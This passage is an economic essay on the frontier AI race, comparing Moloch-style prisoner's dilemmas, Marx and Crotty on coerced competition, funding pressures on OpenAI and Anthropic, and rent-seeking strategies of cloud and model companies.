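The same payoff structure also appears outside machinery and debt, and *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) collects many examples. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, stands for whatever makes civilisation cruel. Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of it but does not quite fit.

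One of the examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's unfiltered waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer alone switches the filter off, that farmer earns $999 and the others earn $699. Whatever the others do, switching off gains a farmer $299, the $300 saved less the $1 of damage from the farm's own waste. The farmers switch off one by one, and when 400 have done so, those 400 earn $600 each, less than they earned when everyone filtered.

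*Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, a set of slides that reprints parts of the essay, also includes its sweatshop example. The owners of competing sweatshops might all like to pay better wages, but any who did so alone would have to charge more and would lose business to the others. Scott Alexander's general rule is that whenever people compete for one thing, someone finds that sacrificing something else helps. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone.

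We can now compare Marx's workshop, the two firms and the fish farms. The figures for Marx's workshop are the return on a day's outlay. "Competing" means that the workshop adopts the new method, a firm builds AI or a fish farm switches off its filter.

| A firm's choice | Its rivals' choice | Marx's workshop | Two firms | Fish farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 9% | 100 | $700 |
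| Compete | Hold back | 18% | 120 | $999 |
| Hold back | Compete | −9% | 50 | −$299 |
| Compete | Compete | 6% | 70 | $0 |

In every column, the outcomes from best to worst are competing alone, general restraint, general competition, and holding back alone. All three cases are therefore prisoner's dilemmas. Marx's case fits only if we measure his capitalists' success by their rate of return. If we measure it by the amount of surplus alone, general competition leaves them where they began, with a shilling a day.

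The accounts also agree that the character of the people involved matters little. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reprints a passage in which Scott Alexander distinguishes his argument from the complaint that capitalists are greedy. Alexander adds that he has read little Marx, but that Marx seems to have understood the difference very well. In *Capital*, individual capitalists experience the laws of capitalist production as motives, so greed is more a symptom than a cause.

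On this view, a lab's stated intentions are weak evidence of how it will behave. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which warns of a race to the bottom among labs, notes that OpenAI's own charter expressed concern about a competitive race that left too little time for safety precautions. OpenAI entered the race anyway, which fits the idea that good intentions cannot withstand competition, but would fit equally well if the intentions had never been strong.

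### Where the accounts part

Scott Alexander takes the payoffs in his examples as given, such as that waste pollutes lakes and that customers like cheap clothes. His argument therefore applies widely, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the prize in a particular race will be. Marx derives the innovator's gain from the gap between its own costs and the typical producer's. He also insists that competition is only the way the laws of capital "assert themselves", and that nobody can analyse it properly without first understanding capital. Crotty derives the payoffs from conditions in the industry, namely how much it costs to enter, how little a firm recovers when it leaves, and how uncertain the outcome is. His account is the most useful of the three for explaining a race among particular companies, because researchers can look up a company's contracts and debts, and because it predicts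 that some firms will be under more pressure than others.

These accounts also differ on who does the forcing. In the lake example, nobody does, and Scott Alexander says he talks of Moloch as if it were an agent precisely to show how far the system is from being one. In Marx's workshop, buyers do so unintentionally by going elsewhere. Crotty and Goldstein add lenders and shareholders, who act deliberately. They have claims on the firm's cash and can take control from managers who fail to pay. But they also restrain investment. In the model, a firm with more debt becomes more cautious and invests less, while rivals drive it to spend beyond what its debts would normally allow. Critics who blame investors for the race still need to explain why investors would want a firm to take that risk.

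The trap may not be peculiar to capitalism. Scott Alexander's examples include arms races between states, cancer, and the spread of farming among people who may have lived better as hunter-gatherers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which examines how people could lose influence to AI by small steps, cites similar arguments about governments. One, by MacInnes and colleagues, is that competition forces states to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. If they are right, laboratories owned by rival governments could end up in the same position as companies.

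Marx's mechanism would not operate between such laboratories, because it needs producers who hire workers and sell on a market. Where it does operate, it has no obvious stopping point, because producers can always find another method, and each success resets the standard that everyone else has to meet. Scott Alexander's process runs only until people have nothing left to sacrifice, as when a farmer on the lake has already switched off the filter.

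The sharpest disagreement is over what would end the trap. Scott Alexander names four things that hold Moloch back: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that competitors sometimes win by giving people what they want, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken them, and his eventual hope is a "Gardener", a power strong enough to look after human values everywhere. Coordination is hard to sustain even in his lake example. When the farmers sign a pact to use filters, one who refuses earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact unravels. A government usually has to enforce such a pact, and he accepts that a government strong enough to fix every such problem may become a tyranny.

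Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume complete selfishness, and that people who were only 95 per cent selfish would be enough to change the outcome. In the lake example they probably would not be. Running a filter costs its owner $299 and gives the other 999 farmers $1 each, so the owner would have to value a dollar of theirs at about 30 cents to keep it on. If being 95 per cent selfish means valuing it at five cents, the owner turns the filter off. In the example of the two firms, holding back costs a firm 20 and saves its rival 50, so the firm would have to value a dollar of its rival's at 40 cents. Managers who answer to shareholders are unlikely to value a competitor's money that highly, though they might give more weight to a catastrophe.

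Crotty puts more faith in institutions. If governments keep demand growing and regulate the big firms through competent bodies independent of the firms, they can settle into what Schumpeter called corespective competition, a mixture of rivalry and restraint in which nobody starts a price war or builds far ahead of demand. Marx's argument gives less reason for hope in an agreement between firms. If firms seek surplus even without competition, and competition only enforces the search, then firms that stopped competing would still look for more surplus, though they could do so more slowly.

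### A few rivals with deep pockets

Marx's law seems to describe a different kind of industry from frontier AI. He writes about many workshops that all make the same article, none of which can hold the price up. Only a handful of companies are building most of America's data centres, according to Janata Weekly, and the richest of them could sustain losses for years. Scott Alexander lists spare resources among the things that hold Moloch back, which suggests that companies like these are among the least trapped by competition.

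The products may be more alike than the objection assumes. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that developing models is becoming a commodity business, because freely available models are approaching the quality of proprietary ones, and that the real competition is over applications and customer relationships. Part of their case was that capabilities were levelling off, but capabilities have since risen steeply. A large jump in capability gives the leader a product that rivals cannot match for a time. But Marx's innovator also has only a temporary lead, so his account can still apply if rivals catch up before the leader recovers its investment.

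Crotty has a better answer on the number of firms. Industries with huge initial costs cannot support many competitors, so they normally consist of a handful of large firms. These firms usually avoid competing in ways that would ruin them all. When that restraint breaks down, competition is worse than it would be among many small producers, because the firms have sunk too much money into the industry to leave. *Perfect Competition*, an essay written partly in answer to Scott Alexander, reaches a similar conclusion. It mainly argues that textbook competition, the kind that strips away everything but price, is rare in practice. But it also describes a harsher condition, "super-perfect competition", in which firms cannot easily leave and produce so much that they cannot even break even. Its examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. Companies pay to enter such a market because they expect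 to dominate it later, but they turn out to be wrong when too many of them expect the same.

Large reserves may prolong the fight. Crotty argues that the firm with the deepest pockets may win even if it is not the most efficient, and rich rivals take longer to exhaust. Suppose each of the two firms in the example has another 500 in the bank. If its rival builds, a firm ends with 570 by building and 550 by refusing, so it still does better by building. But refusing would now leave it smaller instead of putting it out of business. "Coercion" is a strong word for that. It fits a lab that depends on borrowed money and outside investors much better than it fits Alphabet or Microsoft, which could refuse and survive.

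Crotty's theory is also harder to apply to AI because the AI race began while demand was growing very fast. In his history, restraint broke down mainly because demand grew too slowly for the capacity firms had built. His theory does allow for other causes, including aggressive newcomers in a profitable market and rapid technical change, and both were present after 2022. But he did not build it to explain a war over a market that is still expanding, where it is harder to tell coerced spending from hopeful spending.

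Crotty's account also implies that a small group of firms can escape this pressure, because fewer firms make an agreement easier to reach and enforce. Similarly, in Gan's model, each extra lab makes every lab less willing to accept a delay, and the overall risk rises in the cases Gan calibrates. But the restraint Crotty describes covered prices and capacity. The same firms kept competing on new products and better technology, and a firm that fell behind on either could not defend itself if the restraint failed.

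## How the need for funding pushes labs to race

Coerced investment explains why a company with a business to protect would respond to a rival's spending, but OpenAI had no such business when it joined the race. The need for funding fits OpenAI's case better. A lab that cannot pay for its next model out of revenue must raise money from others, and its efforts to persuade them may make it move faster.

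Each generation of models costs far more to train than the last. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took several million dollars of compute and GPT-4 (2023) probably $50 million to $100 million, according to estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites Dario Amodei, who in April 2024 put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion each and expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A lab whose sales don't cover these costs raises the difference from investors, who can't know what the lab will eventually be worth. They look instead for signs that it is ahead, such as new releases, benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and growth in users. Their money pays for a larger model but also brings larger obligations, so the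 lab has to show more progress the next time it raises money.

Some of these obligations are only expectations. An investor who bought OpenAI shares at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and wants a return of 15 per cent a year needs the company to be worth about $1.7 trillion after five years. Nobody can sue if it falls short, but OpenAI would find it harder to raise its next funding round.

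Other obligations are contracts, such as Anthropic's compute commitments, most of which it cannot cancel. Its income is less certain, because its customers mostly pay by use and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Their firm orders came to about $10.8 billion in June 2026. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It would face that pressure to grow even if every rival stopped.

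The simple version of the loop, in which a lab raises money to cover its losses, no longer fits Anthropic well. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It was raising money to grow faster. OpenAI fits better and has publicly explained its need for money at each stage.

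### OpenAI, from donations to ordinary shares

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit whose research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) reported that cash donations had come to $137 million, and that cloud companies had also provided compute credits and discounts.

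OpenAI's founders had a race in mind before OpenAI had any investors. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reprints a 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now the chief executive, doubted that anyone could stop AI from being developed and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The wish to beat a rival came before the need for money, so funding cannot explain why OpenAI entered the race, though it may explain much of what happened next.

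In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, because it expected to need billions of dollars for compute and staff. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that the cap was loose, because an investor who put in $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion.

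In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would concentrate on developing technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. It also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even at its investors' expense, to avoid a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritise. That July, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which would become its exclusive cloud provider.

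OpenAI's plan to put off commercial products lasted about a year. By 2020, according to its 2024 account, it could raise more capital only by showing that its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived. "So we built our first product", it explains. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the funding loop, since OpenAI itself gives the need for capital as its reason for going to market, which reversed a plan it had published. The company was arguing for a further restructuring when it gave this account, so it had some reason to present money as a necessity. But Karen Hao, as Dean summarises her book, reaches much the same conclusion about 2019, that the cost of chips meant OpenAI had to have something investors could make money from.

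In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. By December 2024 it needed more than it had imagined, and investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits helps to explain why. FTC staff note that the profit it could allocate to Microsoft was reportedly capped at $92 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent at roughly $135 billion. If the reported cap had remained, nobody would have paid that much for the stake.

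SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, also made the restructuring a condition of the $22.5 billion it approved for OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control and holds shares worth about $130 billion, according to board chair Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). It now owns about a quarter of the company, whereas under the 2019 design it would have received everything above the caps.

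### Money that comes back as cloud spending

The FTC staff studied three partnerships, using internal documents that the companies had to hand over. The sums below are those the press and the companies had made public by January 2025.

| Partnership | Invested in the lab | Lab's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting anything tied to the latest $4 billion |
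| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The cloud companies received equity or rights to profit, along with a share of the labs' revenue. Some also had a right to be consulted or to exclusive treatment. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal. Another noted that its risk was limited because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

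Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab must spend all of it on the company's cloud, and supplying that compute costs the company $2.5 billion. The company has then paid $2.5 billion for a stake priced at $4 billion, and it can report $4 billion of sales. The lab has exchanged $4 billion of its shares for compute. It could use some of that compute for safety research, but it could not put the money in a bank and wait. These terms make a pause expensive even if the investor never asks the lab to hurry.

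Some of the terms could delay a model's release but were unlikely to speed it up. For example, at least one lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Other terms may have helped a cloud company become a competitor. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's models or methods, and one cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

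For a time, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave OpenAI a direct contractual incentive to reach AGI early. Under the October 2025 terms, once an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights. Microsoft (2026) announced new terms in April that removed this incentive. OpenAI's payments now run to 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud.

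Exclusivity between labs and cloud providers has weakened as the sums involved have grown. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) still said that OpenAI's models for developers were available only through its Azure cloud. That October, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Anthropic has compute contracts with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which also build competing models, though Amazon does so on a smaller scale.

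The cloud companies also profit when a lab's valuation rises. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That gain depended on investors continuing to raise Anthropic's valuation. But Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so any influence they have comes through contracts and the supply of chips.

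### Why a venture fund prefers the long shot

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, have a different reason to favour speed. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Six fail and three return $10 million each. To triple its investors' money, the fund needs $270 million from the tenth, or 27 times what it put into that company.

Now suppose that each of the ten can choose between a cautious plan, which returns $30 million for certain, and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of returning $250 million and an 80 per cent chance of returning nothing. If all ten are cautious, they return $300 million in total. If all ten gamble, they return $500 million on average, and they return more than $300 million about 62 per cent of the time. The fund does better if they all gamble, because it owns a piece of each, but a founder who gambles with a single company will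 probably end up with nothing. If the gamble could also harm the public, the fund would still prefer it, because the fund could lose no more than its $10 million.

This reasoning fits a lab's early backers, such as Khosla Ventures, which invested in OpenAI by 2019, but it fits later investors poorly. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion could make 27 times their money only if the company grew to be worth about $26 trillion. Most of the money in the race now comes from later investors, who have more reason to want steady growth than a small chance of an enormous win.

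### What investors paid for in 2026

Prices rose quickly for both labs, though not at the same time.

| Date | Lab | Money raised or sought | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | – | $61.5 billion |
| 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (stock-market listing) | About $93.5 billion of shares sold | About $1.5 trillion |
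| December 2026 | OpenAI (still raising) | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion (target) |

Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October. On 20 November it announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Under its filing, existing shareholders were to sell some of these shares, so not all of the money went to the company. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above the range first offered. The computing suppliers took part again through a separate investment, which *Anthropic Prices Nasdaq IPO at $83 for $1.5T Valuation* (Basis Desk, 2026) puts at $26 billion.

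OpenAI had a harder time raising money in the autumn. Altman called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The company was then looking for $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it lowered both figures when investors showed less interest than it expected, and that it now plans to list in the first half of 2027. By early December it had raised about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Even the lower target valuation was almost 50% above its March valuation.

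This contrast does not fit well with the idea that investors reward whichever lab has the best model. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI, whose Astra model was impressive while users disliked several of Anthropic's. A few weeks later, investors bought Anthropic's shares above the expected price and held back from OpenAI's. They seem to have given more weight to the labs' finances than to their models. In June, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, had scored the labs on five criteria, none of them a benchmark result: the quality of their revenue, their efficiency with capital, their governance, their independence in compute and how long their advantages would last. It gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8.

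In 2026, labs' funding seems to have depended mainly on revenue. Capability still matters to investors indirectly, because a better model helps to win customers. But pressure for revenue does not always push labs to race, because serving customers uses compute that research also needs.

Warnings of disaster did not put buyers off. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic told them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal business, the company still plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing. If so, that is a subtler effect of needing investors, but the claim rests on one reader's view of the company's motives.

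### Testing and safety commitments beside the funding rounds

If the need for funding drives race behaviours 2 and 3, we would expect labs to shorten their testing and loosen their commitments when they are raising money. Ideally, there would also be evidence that they did so because they needed the money.

The changes in corporate form pass this test. OpenAI gave the need for capital as its reason in both 2019 and 2024, and SoftBank required the second change as a condition of its investment. There is less evidence that the new form made OpenAI less careful. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions and shows that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 replaced the whole statement with a single sentence that does not mention safety. The deleted text included the promise to be unconstrained by a need for financial returns. Ebrahim, a professor of management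 at Tufts University, observes that the removal of the word "safely" coincided with the move towards profit, but neither writer shows that an investor asked for the removal or that OpenAI tested its models any less as a result.

Testing is the harder case. In spring 2025, several events fell within about three weeks:

- On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available.
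- On 31 March, OpenAI announced its $40 billion round.
- On 11 April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, where they had once had months. Its sources were people familiar with the process, and they blamed competitive pressure.
- On 15 April, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones.
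- On 16 April, OpenAI released its o3 model.

A funding round and a rival's launch both came just before the change, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which of them mattered. The reasons people gave point to rivals. The revised framework refers to other developers' conduct and does not mention investors.

Anthropic's case is similar. It announced a $30 billion round on 12 February 2026, and on 24 February it published a new version of its safety policy that dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures already in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such a commitment made little sense for one company alone if its competitors were racing ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as taking much the same position on pacing, in that the company will admit outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole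 industry does. On the public evidence, the timing of the round and the new policy is no more than a coincidence, and not a surprising one. Anthropic also raised money in May and November, so almost any change it made that year would have come within a few months of a funding round.

The game-theoretic account therefore better explains the stated reasons for weaker safety commitments, while the funding account better explains corporate form. The two may also work together. A lab that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute has more to lose from falling behind, so it would fear a rival's launch more than a lab with no debts would. Testing this would require comparing how labs with large and small compute commitments react to the same launch, and there are too few labs to do that with any confidence.

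### Labs that do not need the money

The obvious objection is that Google and Meta also race, although they can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. Both also borrow, but neither has to win over investors before each new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before the document describing its safety tests, and both companies dropped their opposition to military uses of AI in the same period as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can therefore behave in either way without needing outside funding.

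One reply is that listed companies also answer to investors, who can sell their shares. This reply is weak for Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could ignore other shareholders for a long time. A better reply is that the loop created the challengers these companies responded to. Microsoft's money paid for much of the work that led to ChatGPT, and Alphabet then had a search business to defend, as in Crotty's theory. But Altman's 2015 email suggests that OpenAI was a response to Google, so rivalry existed before the loop started.

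The need for funding can also hold a lab back. OpenAI has had to lower its targets because investors would not pay what it asked, and if the shortfall lasts it will have to cut spending or find more revenue. Anthropic had more room to pause because it had cash and had completed its listing, which came in the same autumn as the voluntary slowdown. Google and Meta can continue for as long as their main businesses stay profitable, even if outside investors would not fund them.

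## The race as a bid for monopoly rents

The need for outside money cannot be what keeps Google and Meta in the race. Theorists of rent suggest that these companies stay in it because whoever controls something that other businesses need in order to use AI could charge them for it for years.

### Rent and ordinary profit

The geographer Brett Christophers defines rent in *Rentier Capitalism* (2020) as income from controlling a scarce asset "under conditions of limited or no competition" (quoted in Moreno Zacares, *Euphoria of the Rentier*). The asset can be physical, like land, or a legal right, like a patent. The Bennett School (2021), a public policy institute in Cambridge, stresses that in Christophers's account the users must also be captive, meaning that they cannot bargain or switch to another provider. One of Christophers's examples is Thames Water, which supplies London and has little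 incentive to improve its pipes because its customers cannot leave.

Suppose a service costs $100 a year to run, and investors in that kind of business normally expect a $10 return. If anyone can offer the service, the price settles near $110 and the $10 is ordinary profit. If one company controls an asset that the service depends on, and customers cannot do without the service, the company might charge $150, and the extra $40 is rent.

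Investors who want a 10 per cent return would pay about $400 for an asset that brings in $40 of rent every year for ever. Companies competing for such an asset could therefore spend heavily, and could easily spend more in total than it is worth. If rivals could copy the asset after three months, it would be worth only about $10. Marx's innovator likewise earns the extra two shillings a day only until the other workshops catch up.

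Thames Water is an odd model for AI because a company with captive customers has no reason to hurry, whereas the hyperscalers are spending more every year. Monopoly rents can explain the race only if the companies are still competing for them or fear losing those they collect now.

### Four accounts of who collects

Nick Srnicek, who teaches digital economy at King's College London, began with platforms, which are digital services such as marketplaces and app stores that connect their users. In a summary of *Platform Capitalism* (2016) for the LSE Review of Books, he argues that idle capital paid for companies to build an infrastructure for extracting data, and that these companies tend to grow fast and monopolise their core business. In *Value, rent and platform capitalism* (2021), he rejects the view that platforms get their income from the unpaid labour of their users. He treats that income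 as rent, a claim on value produced elsewhere, and links it to the stagnation of the wider economy.

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, studies what she calls intellectual monopolies, firms that keep control of knowledge that many other organisations helped to produce. *Big Tech knowledge predation and the implications for development* compares how Google, Amazon and Microsoft collaborate on research with how they share ownership of patents, and concludes that they take knowledge from their partners. In *The Rulers* (2026), Rikap draws on 112 interviews at very large firms to argue that even companies like Disney and Walmart depend on these three for AI. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) divides the income from this arrangement into a rent on knowledge and something more like the rent on land, which customers pay to store and process their data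 in someone else's cloud.

A cloud company can earn money from the same model in several ways. It earns a fee when a customer uses the model through its cloud, charges for the processing, and takes a share of the profits if it owns part of the lab (Rikap 2024, *Antitrust Policy and Artificial Intelligence*). It can also gain control without buying another company. Microsoft, for example, hired two of the three founders of Inflection, a start-up it had funded, and many of the employees. Cerkez (2026), in *AI interregnum*, reports that Srnicek calls this approach "control without ownership".

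The French economist Cédric Durand, in *Technoféodalisme* (2020), and Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, in *Technofeudalism* (2023), go further and compare big technology firms to feudal lords. Lords took part of what peasants produced because they controlled the land, without hiring anyone or selling anything. Durand sees users as tied to platforms much as peasants were tied to land, and thinks the big firms compete to control data and users more than to produce things cheaply. Varoufakis argues that rent has displaced profit as the main source of economic power, and that the system is therefore no longer capitalism. He describes businesses that sell through Amazon as vassals who hand over a cut of every sale.

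The technology critic Evgeny Morozov argued in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) that the digital economy is still capitalist. Companies like Google invest heavily, compete with one another and sell a product. Capitalists have always taken things by force or with the state's help, so their doing so now is not evidence of a new system.

The AI race supports Morozov on investment. A lord could collect dues without improving the land, but a lab that stopped investing would soon have an outdated model. Durand could answer that lords spent heavily on war to take land from one another. That comparison would fit spending to capture customers better than spending to cut costs, and AI companies do both. But the claim about rent does not depend on the claim about feudalism, and Srnicek and Rikap make the former without treating capitalism as over.

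### Srnicek's four strategies

*Silicon Empires* (Srnicek, 2026) divides the AI industry into four layers, which from bottom to top are hardware, infrastructure, models and applications, the products that people use. Nvidia dominates hardware. In infrastructure, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 64 per cent of the world's cloud business. The upper two layers are more crowded. In 2023, 96 organisations released 182 new foundation models, the general models on which others build.

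AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so most of the money comes later, when someone turns it into products for particular industries. The company that pays for the invention may not be the one that profits. Mainstream economists study the same problem. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj ask whether AI firms can keep control of the knowledge they produce, and whether newcomers need specialised assets that established firms can restrict. Srnicek identifies four ways companies try to solve this problem.

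Amazon follows the infrastructure strategy. It builds data centres and charges anyone who runs AI in them, so it gains when AI spreads, whichever lab is ahead. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* reports that Amazon agreed to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic and also made a large cloud deal with OpenAI. Microsoft does much the same. Cerkez describes, for example, how it invested in Paige, a healthcare AI company, and brought Paige's products onto its Azure cloud. Cloud companies also give start-ups free credits. Rikap points out that the credits cost the provider very little, and that a start-up that builds its product on one cloud will probably end up selling it there.

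OpenAI follows the frontier strategy, which means it tries to stay ahead with a model that many businesses adapt to their own purposes, and charges for access. This works only while its model is better than the alternatives, and keeping it better is very expensive. The lab must also divide its effort between research and selling. According to Jacobin's review of his book, Srnicek sees AGI as a way out of this problem. A model that could do the work of every industry would not need other companies to turn it into products, so the lab could collect the money itself.

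Google follows the conglomerate strategy of owning every layer. It has designed its own AI chips for about a decade, runs a large cloud, trains leading models and builds products for industries such as healthcare. It expects to make its money mainly from the products, so its models do not have to earn a profit on their own.

Meta followed the open strategy and published the weights of its Llama models. This saved on research, because outside developers could improve the models and Meta could bring those improvements into its own systems. Meta sold no cloud services and its income came from advertising, so free models did not undercut anything it sold.

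Each strategy implies a policy on race behaviour 6, whether to publish models or sell access to them.

| Strategy | Where the firm expects to collect | Implied policy on models | What the firm had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (Amazon) | Use of its cloud | Host everyone's models and welcome free ones | Offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology, and published its own Ergo model |
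| Frontier (OpenAI) | Access to the best model | Keep the best model closed | Sold access, though it published two smaller models in 2025 |
| Conglomerate (Google) | Products built on its models | Keep the best models closed | Sold access to Gemini and published the smaller Gemma models |
| Open (Meta) | Advertising in its own apps | Publish | Published Llama, then stopped |

The categories overlap. Jacobin's review lists DeepSeek under both the frontier and the open strategies, and Cerkez says that most companies use more than one. But the table shows why companies that all say they are racing treat their models so differently. Of the four, only the frontier lab must make its money from the model itself.

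### Making someone else's layer cheap

Suppose a business will pay $100 for a task that needs both a model and cloud computing. If the only good model costs $60, the cloud company can charge at most $40. If good models are free, the cloud company can charge up to $100, provided the customer cannot easily move to another cloud. The owner of one layer therefore gains when another layer becomes competitive, and may pay to make that happen.

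A fair amount of evidence suggests that firms behave this way. When DeepSeek released a cheap model about as capable as ChatGPT, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it as a step towards AI being everywhere, although Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI. Microsoft also invested in Mistral, a French competitor of OpenAI. Rikap thinks that encouraging competition among such companies pushes them to specialise, which makes them less likely to become Microsoft's rivals. The cloud companies are also trying to weaken their chip suppliers. Srnicek describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google are designing their own chips, and how Microsoft, Google and Meta are helping to develop Triton, a free alternative to the software that ties AI developers to Nvidia. Labs similarly try to weaken the cloud companies by signing contracts with several of them at once.

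The race games described earlier do not predict this. Their players all want to finish first, so a player that paid to make its rivals' work cheaper would be wasting money. A game theorist could add layers to the model, but would need a theory like Srnicek's to know which firms own which layers. According to Public Seminar, Srnicek also traces the firms' disagreements over chip exports to their positions.

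Meta's move away from open weights is harder to explain, because the company still earned its money from advertising and was still behind its leading competitors. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025) described an apparent emergency at Meta after the release of Llama 4. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* reports that Meta has since dropped open weights, at least so far, and that the licences on other open models have become stricter. In October 2026 Meta introduced Muse Wonder, which the testing company Artificial Analysis scored at 44 on its index of model ability, against 65 for Anthropic's best model.

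Meta may have decided that outsiders' improvements to Llama were worth less than it had hoped. It may also want to charge for models that now cost it far more to develop. Neither reason follows from its place among the four layers, which suggests that a company's source of income is not enough to predict its policy on openness. Amazon's policy fits its source of income better. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo.

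### Where customers are captive

If the race is a bid for monopoly rents, firms should compete hardest over the layer of the industry that customers cannot leave, and that layer should earn more than an ordinary return. Neither would follow if every firm simply wanted the best model. Evidence on both predictions includes how long leads last, how prices move, how easily customers can switch and how large margins are.

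Raschka estimated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Ergo was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task, and Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. Both estimates leave out models that labs have not released, so the true lead is probably longer.

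The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reaches a similar result in a 2026 policy brief that tracks which models offer the best performance for their price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model in that group rose from two to eight, and a place in it usually lasted only a few months. Because the measure rewards low prices as well as ability, it is a poor guide to who has the most capable model, but it shows that buyers have a changing set of good options.

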